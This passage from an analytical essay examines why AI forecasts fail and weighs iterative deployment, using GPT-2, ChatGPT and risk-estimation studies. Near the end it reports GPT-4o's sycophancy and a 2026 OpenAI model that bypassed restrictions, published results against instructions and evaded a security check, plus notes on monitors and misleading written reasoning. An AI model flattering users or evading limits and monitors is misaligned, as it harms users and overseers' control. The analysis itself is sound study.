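Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But people who were trying to build general AI gave dates much like the futurists', while other AI researchers were more cautious. This may be partly because optimists are more likely to try to build general AI. AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection makes a group's median date about two decades earlier. It expects voluntary statements to be earlier than survey answers by less than another decade, since people have more reason to publish an early date. Both effects make the published record look more optimistic than the field.

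The resemblance to failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI within 22 years. Forecasts with longer deadlines could not yet be checked, so nobody could tell whether they were more accurate.

Repeating "twenty years" isn't necessarily irrational either. Suppose a researcher thinks that each year brings a 3.4% chance of the decisive discovery. He will give it an even chance of happening within twenty years, and if it hasn't happened a decade later, he can consistently give the same answer. But each year without the discovery should slightly lower his confidence in the 3.4% figure, which implies only a one-in-eight chance of going sixty years without it.

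Some people suspect a more personal motive. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of those fell within five years of it, which is little support for the law.

### Taking one ability for many

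After a machine does something impressive, people often assume that the field is that much closer to human-level AI. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to treat every improvement as a step along a single path to general intelligence. Mitchell reports that Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

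The fallacy makes forecasts too early, as it did with Simon's 1957 predictions, which he based on a few small programs. Nobody can tell from a first success alone how far a method will go. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why AI is harder than we think*, called it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was such a step, because the model could learn a task from a few examples. Later language models wrote software and reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, so the reply has held up better than Mitchell's example. Language models may never reach human-level intelligence, but a sceptic who dismisses every success will expect the next one too late.

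The early belief that chess contained the core of intelligence was a similar mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explains why people make it so easily. If a stranger correctly says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume he could also tell us what shape a Frisbee is and whether a baby could play, because in people such abilities usually go together. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could label the photograph but could not answer either of those further questions. Brooks calls inferring the wider abilities from the label confusing performance with competence. Chatbots can now answer both questions, but an AI system can still do a task well and lack other abilities that a person who did it well would usually have.

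Using one task as a proxy can also make forecasts too late. Someone who thinks a game requires all of human intelligence will not expect a machine to win until it has all of that intelligence. This may explain the hundred-year forecast for Go. The same belief about chess could lead an enthusiast to expect too much from a champion chess program, and a sceptic to think there would never be one.

The names researchers give to programs and tests add to the confusion. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He called these "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the code "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. A system can sometimes do well on a "reading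 comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people. Brooks makes a similar point about "suitcase words" (Minsky's term) such as "learn", which cover many different things when we apply them to people.

Misleading names mostly lead experts to predict consequences too early. Hinton's advice on radiologists is an example, because "reading scans" sounds like the whole job. Names probably had little effect on forecasts of benchmark scores, since a score is the same number whatever the test is called. Someone who believes that a test requires real understanding may also expect high scores later than they arrive, if there is a shortcut.

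### What comes easily to people

Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a small, recent addition. We don't notice the older skills because they take us no effort.

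People who judge difficulty by their own effort will expect robots too early and mathematics too late. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 made both errors, expecting AI to win at Angry Birds decades before it could do publishable mathematics. That same year Andrew Ng, a leading neural network researcher, proposed the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks he vastly underestimated how much goes on in that second. Driverless cars seem to support her view, since much of driving consists of such quick judgements.

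Experts can know about the problem and still make bad forecasts. By 1962, Good had recognised that a lizard's intelligence was the hard part, but he forecast a date of 1978.

Mitchell used the paradox mainly to explain why progress was slow. The reply to her pointed out that it also gives a reason to expect fast progress, because if chess and Go were easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. That was a better guide to the next five years than most experts' forecasts. Mitchell had listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and ChatGPT appeared less than two years later. The reply suggests a further distinction, between tasks for which a system can get almost unlimited data and tasks for which it can't. This helps explain why machines learned conversation so soon, since there is a great deal of text to learn from, and perhaps why robots have been slower, since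 recordings of useful physical work are much scarcer.

Mitchell's list also includes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body. She thinks that nearly all AI research assumes this, and that the assumption makes human-level AI seem closer than it is. The evidence so far is mixed. Text-trained chatbots gave the right answer about LeCun's object on a table, which counts against the view that such knowledge requires a body, but this did not give them the physical skill to clear the table.

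### Plans and trends

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have overrun. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that managers estimate projects quite well when they are not directly involved in them. The fallacy leads people to predict success too early. Schank's unkept ten-year promise is the clearest example, and the Dartmouth organisers' hopes for one summer are another. Company heads whose six-month promises take up to 18 months may be making a milder form of this error.

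If this is the main problem, outsiders should make better forecasts. But in METR's trial of AI programming tools, the economists and machine learning experts, who had no tasks to finish, made less accurate forecasts than the developers.

Shannon identified an error in the other direction in 1963. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that people extend the past along a straight line, although science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months and has just reached 1.5 hours. It grew by 45 minutes in the last four months, so a straight line gives 3 hours after another eight months, while two more doublings give 6. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents started from 1.5 hours, and their median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours.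 Those figures are close to the straight line, but we do not know how the respondents reached them, and some may have expected the doubling to slow down.

A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100. Scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near the top. Extending the slow early trend in a straight line gives forecasts that are too low, while extending the steep part soon gives forecasts that are too high. This may partly explain why forecasts were far below the result on MATH, which began at 6.9%, and somewhat above it on SWE-bench Verified, which began at 55%.

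Brooks worries that people assume exponential growth too readily. Around 2007 he used to show sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had, which had doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Another ten doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. The largest iPhone that year had 256, because people stopped paying for more space once they could carry all their music. A trend can also reach a physical limit, or may never have been exponential. Brooks argued that AI progress had never been exponential, because deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and nobody had predicted its success.

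His warning applies best to forecasts that derive the date of human-level AI from the speed of computers. Armstrong and Sotala found many of these, and the forecasters often assumed without argument that no new insight was necessary. But a trend with few data points can last. Gordon Moore had four data points when he predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. His forecast covered only ten years, and the growth continued for about fifty, though the doubling time lengthened to more than two years.

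Software developers may also misjudge how quickly people adopt technology. Brooks says they are used to releasing new versions at almost no cost and forget how long people keep physical equipment. He had seen factories running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990, and expected many cars sold in 2017 to be on the road in 2040. A van drove itself 20 kilometres along a public motorway in 1987, but thirty years later there was still no driverless service. This mistake leads forecasters to predict AI's use too early, but it does not affect their forecasts of its abilities.

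Brooks also cites Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasts about driverless cars fit the first half of the law, but since 2021 forecasters have often underestimated how much AI benchmark scores would improve within a single year. These forecasts don't necessarily contradict the law, because it concerns effects, and people may overestimate what a technology will change next year while underestimating what it will be able to do.

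Nearly all the mistakes that Brooks and Mitchell describe make forecasts too early, but their own assessments tended to err the other way. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was probably true, and he didn't say when it would change, but he presented it as a sign that AI capable of improving AI was far away. Nine years later, AI was writing three-quarters of Google's new code. Brooks had also quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and added that he should perhaps be wary of making that mistake himself.

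### Money, publicity and old quarrels

Bold forecasts can attract funding and publicity. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune that when money for AI was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new boom would end in the same disappointment. Exaggeration had attracted publicity from the start. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

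Such incentives usually make public forecasts too early. Musk's promises about self-driving cars are a good example, since Tesla was selling the software. The explanation works less well when nobody gains from a bold answer. More than half of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll were too optimistic, although answering a poll brings little publicity or money. The Hypermind contest and METR's trial offered people money for accuracy, but their forecasts still had large errors, in opposite directions. An incentive to exaggerate also does not show that a forecast is wrong. According to Todd, the heads of AI companies have recently been closer to the truth than many people with less to gain.

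After a field loses its funding and reputation, the incentives reverse, and researchers who saw it happen have good reason to keep early dates to themselves. Mitchell remembers that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had failed so publicly.

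Sociologists of technology have studied how shared expectations change the outcomes people forecast. Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say that a technology is coming, funders and rivals plan for it, and the researchers then have to deliver it. Moore's law worked partly this way, because chip makers planned their products around it and assumed that competitors would do the same. Japan's Fifth Generation project drew the United States and Britain into starting their own programmes, but those promises failed anyway. Shared expectations can thus help a forecast come true or lead many people to make the same mistake. They also make agreement among experts a poor measure of the evidence.

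Donald MacKenzie's 1990 study of missile guidance suggests that people who are committed to a technology but don't build it are the most likely to be too sure of it. He found that they had the fewest doubts, while builders knew the technology's weaknesses and more distant outsiders tended to distrust it. METR's trial loosely fits this pattern, since the developers who would have to use the tools expected the smallest gain, though they still expected far too much.

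In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also attribute the overconfidence to the field's history. Neural network researchers were told for decades that their methods would never work, and then proved the sceptics wrong on one task after another. When someone now doubts that AI can predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume the doubter is another uninformed outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor think the new doubts are different, because these outcomes depend on future events and social conditions that can't be learned from examples the way the contents of a picture can.

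They also say that researchers know too little about the work they expect to automate. They compare announcing that AI will end a profession to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers. Machine learning had its early commercial success in advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a benchmark score was high enough. In medicine or driving, most of the effort comes after that.

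Hinton fits every part of this account. He worked on neural networks when most researchers had given up on them, he was right, and he then gave confident advice about a profession that was not his own. If the explanation is correct, experts' predicted dates should be too early, especially for how AI is used and what consequences it has. The essay now looks less accurate about what AI would be able to do. In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that talk of imminent human-level AI had lost touch with reality, and they criticised the belief that larger versions of existing networks would be enough to reach it. Systems built largely in that way have since improved much faster than most forecasters expected. That does not prove the belief correct, but past success was a better reason for confidence than they thought.

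### How much does missing feedback explain?

| Cause | Direction of error | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Little or late feedback | Either | Experts' dates for human-level AI |
| Progress that depends on new insights | Either | The sudden success of deep learning |
| Optimists join the field and publish more | Too early | Dates given by AGI researchers |
| First-step fallacy | Too early | Simon's forecasts of 1957 |
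| One task as a proxy for intelligence | Too early for general ability, too late for the task | Chess and Go |
| Misleading names | Too early | "Reading" scans in radiology |
| Ignoring Moravec's paradox | Too early for perception and movement, too late for mathematics | The survey of 2016 |
| Planning fallacy | Too early | Schank's ten years |
| Reading exponential growth as a straight line | Too late | MATH in 2022 |
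| Seeing exponential growth everywhere | Too early | Dates derived from computing power |
| Ignoring how long people keep equipment | Too early for use | Driverless cars |
| Funding and publicity | Too early in booms, too late or silent after a collapse | Musk's promises |
| Having proved earlier sceptics wrong | Too early | Hinton on radiologists |

A lack of feedback lets a forecaster's error persist, but something else has to make the forecaster too optimistic or too pessimistic in the first place. Missing feedback has the most effect on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because someone can hold the same mistaken view for a whole career without any event contradicting it. The second premise is sound for those forecasts, although even plentiful feedback would not prevent the errors that arise because optimists tend to choose careers in AI and insights are hard to predict.

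The premise is much weaker for nearer forecasts. Weather forecasters, professional bridge players and bookmakers, who soon learn whether they were right, are well calibrated. Steinhardt's forecasts of benchmark scores improved greatly after one year of results, though this evidence covers only one forecaster and one year. But Musk and the developers in METR's trial misjudged products they had plenty of experience with. Musk also had reasons for optimism that data could not remove, and the developers never saw the comparison that would have corrected them.

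Some errors could have been corrected without waiting. In 2016, Hinton could have learned by asking any hospital how much of a radiologist's work is not reading images.

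## The argument for learning from early deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave the failure of expert forecasts as a reason to release AI early. (It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is generally smarter than people.) It argued that planning is very hard without experience of the systems, because "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". The company proposed to release weaker systems first, learn from them and adapt, to avoid situations where people have only "one shot to get it right".

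OpenAI expected two benefits from early deployment. Developers would learn from "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and everyone else would have time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules while the stakes were still fairly low. The second benefit could be real even if nobody's forecasts improved, because a government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can still write sensible rules for the chatbots people already use.

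### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried releasing a system in steps four years earlier. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

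In May the company added a plan it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions, with time between them for people to study each one and judge its effects. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of misuse, but no plan yet for larger versions |
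| May | 355 million | A much lower risk of misuse than with the full model; many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had copied GPT-2; 72% of one group of readers found its news articles credible, against 83% for real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Readers gave its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version |

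OpenAI's decision to release the full model depended partly on the earlier stages. In August, it warned that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still stop the full release. When it published the full model in November, it cited the small rise in credibility as one reason for doing so.

However, most of what OpenAI learned came from research rather than public use. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed readers. A terrorism research group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. None of this required a public release, and OpenAI had given partners the full model privately. The public releases mainly added the observation that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and OpenAI conceded that it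 could not know of every threat. GPT-2 therefore gives only weak support to the third premise, that real use supplies feedback that tests do not.

A staged release gives people time to learn only if the developer keeps control of the stages. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI at first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

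### Continuous and discontinuous progress

By 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a mistaken idea of how AGI would arrive. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained that it used to expect a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress is like that, developers can learn little about the powerful system from weaker ones, and can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

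OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that deployment helps safety, because developers can learn from today's system how to make the next one safe and useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that this position fits well with the company's commercial strategy. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

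For the argument to work, progress must be slow enough for people to learn from each release, as well as smooth. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. A developer who needs four months to learn from a release and correct its faults will apply the lessons to a system that can handle tasks twice as long. If the developer needs a year, the tasks will be eight times as long. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its 2023 plan. Even if the transition to AGI began slowly, the company expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", when mistakes would matter most.

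The size of each step also depends on how often developers release systems. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar, Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it may one day limit a system to trusted users, or release only the system's outputs.

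Miles Brundage, the former policy lead in Nolan's headline, wrote the GPT-2 announcement with Dario Amodei and others. He objected that the 2019 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned each time. He also denied that any of the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

The 2019 announcement supports him about the motive, since it cited fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. The evidence about the steps is a little less clear. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported that it switched to a staged release in May. So OpenAI was cautious from the start but decided on the steps about three months later.

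Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI, in its new account, treated safety concerns as alarmist, so that it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He is right that one harmless release is poor evidence that the caution was excessive. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, it should have expected no serious misuse nine times out of ten. It is better to ask whether avoiding that 10% risk was worth a nine-month delay. The doctrine of iterative deployment does not answer this, because companies can claim to follow it whether they wait a week or nine months between stages.

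### Learning from experiments without a release

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argues against relying on theory alone. It says that rapid progress in science and engineering needs "close contact with our object of study", and that someone who only reasons about future AI may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic had found it very difficult to predict even how the next systems would behave.

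But Anthropic's evidence came mostly from training and testing models, not from customers. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

People can therefore accept OpenAI's case against relying on theory and still reject its case for early release. Anthropic argues that researchers need the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in them, but that only justifies building such models, not releasing them. Anthropic also gives a reason to doubt that people will always learn the right lessons from a continuous series of systems. Some problems may arise only once a system is clever enough to deceive people, and in the worst case everything could look fine until very powerful systems exist.

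Defenders of early release can reply that testing in the laboratory misses too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how systems behave in practice, and that the variety of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every failure. OpenAI made a similar point in July 2026, after staff use of a long-running model revealed failures that its tests had missed. It now recommends combining tests with limited, monitored use, and widening access only after fixing the problems found. This is a weaker claim than saying that the public must be involved early.

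### Trial and error before AI

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning from mistakes long before AI companies existed. He compared two strategies for dealing with risk, anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. In *Searching for Safety*, he argued that resilience is usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

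Wildavsky argued that trials reveal dangers nobody predicted, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected. In his view, avoiding a known risk can also expose people to an unknown one. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thought, gives his example of chemicals that are very slightly toxic but have long been used. If a government bans them, manufacturers may switch to substances that people know much less about. Wildavsky also argued that most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error, so rules that permit only the "safest" current practice prevent people from finding a safer one.

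Wildavsky kept to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four days after the accident, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of American Scientist, he denied that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" (Wildavsky, 1979). He thought accidents showed that risk is part of life.

Wildavsky also recognised a limit to this argument. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people can simply react to difficulties they can overcome, but that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, they have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This is close to the fourth premise, that feedback arrives while people can still correct the error.

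The size of the trials matters too. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason magazine's review of *Searching for Safety*, describes resilience as very large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown. Some fail, and the others learn from them. A trial of an AI system with a few hundred customers fits that description. A general release fits it less well, because one company decides to make it and any fault reaches all the users at once. But each user is still running a small trial of a kind, since people who use a chatbot for different purposes will discover different things about it.

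### Rare failures

Deployment might correct faults in a system, beliefs about how people will use it, or beliefs about how fast AI is improving. The case is strongest for faults, because real use involves far more attempts than any test.

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the formula gives the following figures.

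| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If a system fails once in every 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will probably see no failures, while a million uses will almost certainly include at least one. Passing all 10,000 tests doesn't show that the system is safe. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 3,300, and a system with that rate would fail about 300 times in a million uses.

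The same arithmetic shows why the steps matter. Suppose the developer needs a week to correct the fault after first seeing it. In a limited release with 50,000 uses a day, the first failure will appear after two days on average, and three or four more will follow before the correction. In a general release with ten million uses a day, about 700 more will follow. The developer learns of the fault about two days sooner from the general release, but users suffer about 200 times as many failures.

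These figures assume that uses are independent. Real failures may come in clusters, for example because one person keeps repeating the request that causes them. If failures always came in runs of ten, with the same overall rate, the chance of seeing any in a million uses would be only 63%. Similarly, testers who run a hundred requests a hundred times each learn much less than they would from 10,000 different requests.

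The comparison also depends on tests resembling real use. GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator 21 times as often as Williams and colleagues had forecast. At the real rate, 10,000 conversations had a 97% chance of including at least one case, compared with 16% at the forecast rate. Most of the largest errors in their forecasts arose because the software around the model in the simulation did not match the real service. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

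Testing can also reveal failures that ordinary users would rarely encounter, since testers who deliberately try to make a system fail may find them in a few hundred attempts. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for this when estimating how often failures will happen.

Finally, someone has to notice a failure and report it. If people report one failure in ten, a million uses have a 63% chance of producing a report. If they report one in a hundred, the chance is 10%, the same as the chance that a tester who catches every failure would find this one in 10,000 tests. Users who believe a false answer will not report it, and neither will criminals who get the help they asked for. Developers can use software to search conversations for failures, but Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often relies on a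 model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to make misleading.

Researchers can partly make up for small tests without waiting for a release. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 requests would be to draw out a harmful answer. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method, which starts with 309 requests in 25 wordings each, estimates the risk from 30% of the resulting set, and uses that estimate to model the risk from the rest.

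Both methods deal with the number of requests but not with new kinds of request. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source. Williams and colleagues, who build their simulations from real conversations with earlier models, concede that those conversations may not reveal dangers created by a new model's new abilities. The best argument that another release would add something to such a simulation is that it would show what people try once the system can do something its predecessor could not.

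### How people use AI, and how fast it improves

Tests can show how a model responds to a request, but not what the public will ask it to do, so real use is a natural source of evidence about users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) claims that the company learned far more about misuse from two years of offering its models to outside developers than it could have from research alone. The company had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, but it then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products.

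OpenAI had also limited the length of the text its model could produce, because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles. A pilot study with selected customers was enough to show that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. However, this kind of evidence covers only the misuse that a developer detects, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of it.

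Early deployment provides the weakest evidence about the pace of AI progress. A release shows what one system can do at one time, but measuring pace requires comparing systems built at different times. Having more users can reveal more about the current system, but almost nothing about how much better the next one will be.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the length of task AI can complete is equally likely to double every four months or every seven. Four months later, the best measurement shows that a new system can complete tasks twice as long. If such measurements typically miss by about half a doubling in either direction, his confidence in the faster rate should rise only from 50% to about 59%. If he waits a year and the tasks are eight times as long as at the start, it should rise to about 96%. Nearly all of the added confidence comes from waiting, and a million extra users in the first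 four months could not have provided it.

The measurement doesn't require a public release either, because a developer can let outsiders test an unreleased system and publish the score. The researchers who forecast MATH and MMLU scores learned of their errors from published results, not from watching people use the models.

A release can still correct people who did not know what AI could already do. ChatGPT met five milestones years before the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected. This was useful evidence about the pace of progress, but only because the researchers had given dated forecasts to compare with the system. Everyday use provides no such comparison and can mislead people. Programmers in METR's trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

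Early deployment gives the weakest signal about when human-level AI will arrive, the subject of many of the failed forecasts that OpenAI's argument starts with. A researcher who thinks one essential discovery is missing can reasonably keep the same forecast even if every new release improves on the last, because better versions of existing systems do not show when someone will make that discovery.

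## What deployment revealed that forecasts and tests had missed

Deployment may still correct more modest forecasts than dates for human-level AI, such as how a system will behave and how people will use it. Six cases, four from OpenAI and two from medicine, give some idea of how well it does this.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in a private trial in June 2020. It had prepared mainly for people using GPT-3 to write political disinformation and Codex, its programming model, to write malware. It also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen some of this misuse, but not how common it would be.

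The company also changed its mind about long texts after its pilot study showed that length limits barely affected violations. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be more dangerous than long articles. The pilot doesn't establish this, because it measured how often people broke the rules, not how much harm each kind of text did.

Real use also exposed weaknesses in the tests. Some public test sets used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write, and others used prompts unlike those of real customers. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic text and software to detect content such as harassment, and used both to improve the training data of later models. It admitted that it could have filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data more aggressively, and explained that it had at first thought of the model as an internal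 research project.

It is hard to tell how quickly OpenAI learned all this, because it published its account 21 months after access began and didn't date the discoveries. OpenAI said it had been slower to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It had stopped "hundreds" of people or groups, but didn't say how many customers it had or estimate how many offenders it had missed.

OpenAI underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. When the company released it on 30 November 2022, staff saw it as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology that would let them collect public feedback and fix some flaws, according to Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company worried ChatGPT, which could not do arithmetic, would be a dud. According to a press account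 that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT reached a million within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January 2023.

No test of the model's abilities could have revealed this. A small trial might have shown that people enjoyed the chatbot, but not how fast they would tell one another about it. Of the six cases, ChatGPT therefore best supports the third premise, that real use gives feedback that theory and pre-deployment tests do not. Plans changed quickly too. By February 2023 Microsoft, which had made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, was building the technology into Office and its search engine Bing.

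But OpenAI learned how much the public wanted a product, not how fast AI was progressing. It also seems to have been poorly prepared to learn from the launch, since many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know it had happened. Much of the evidence for the low expectations comes from people interviewed after the product's enormous success, who may remember their expectations as lower than they were. The bets are better evidence because people made them in advance, but we know of them from only one employee.

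### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by scoring their answers on several things, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably weakened the influence of the one that had limited flattery, according to the early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

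OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than these testers' impressions and released the update. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it, but the launch process included no test for it.

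OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, staff could tell that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

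OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behaviour or personality problems could now block a launch, even when the figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It said one of the biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before and had not made a main focus of its safety work.

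The quick withdrawal is good evidence for the fourth premise, that feedback can arrive while people can still correct the error. It supports the third less well. Real users in the small trial approved of the model, but their approval was misleading because the model's fault was that it pleased people too much. Users' ratings had probably helped to cause that fault. The first warning came from staff before the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had already written down the standard that the model failed to meet, so it could have tested for it.

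### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It was good enough at this to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, and the company's tests did not cover a model that would keep looking for a way round one. During this limited use, the model took several unauthorised actions. In one case it got past a restriction and published a result outside the company, although it had been told to share it only internally. In another it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

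OpenAI changed its view of how to supervise such systems. It concluded that checking a model's actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. It paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can stop the work. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, wrote new tests based on the failures, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

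To test the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations with them in place. OpenAI gave no figures, but said the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and judged the ones they missed to be minor. The test was fairly easy, since staff had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents. A better sign is that OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It did not say how long the model had been in use before the pause, or how long the pause lasted.

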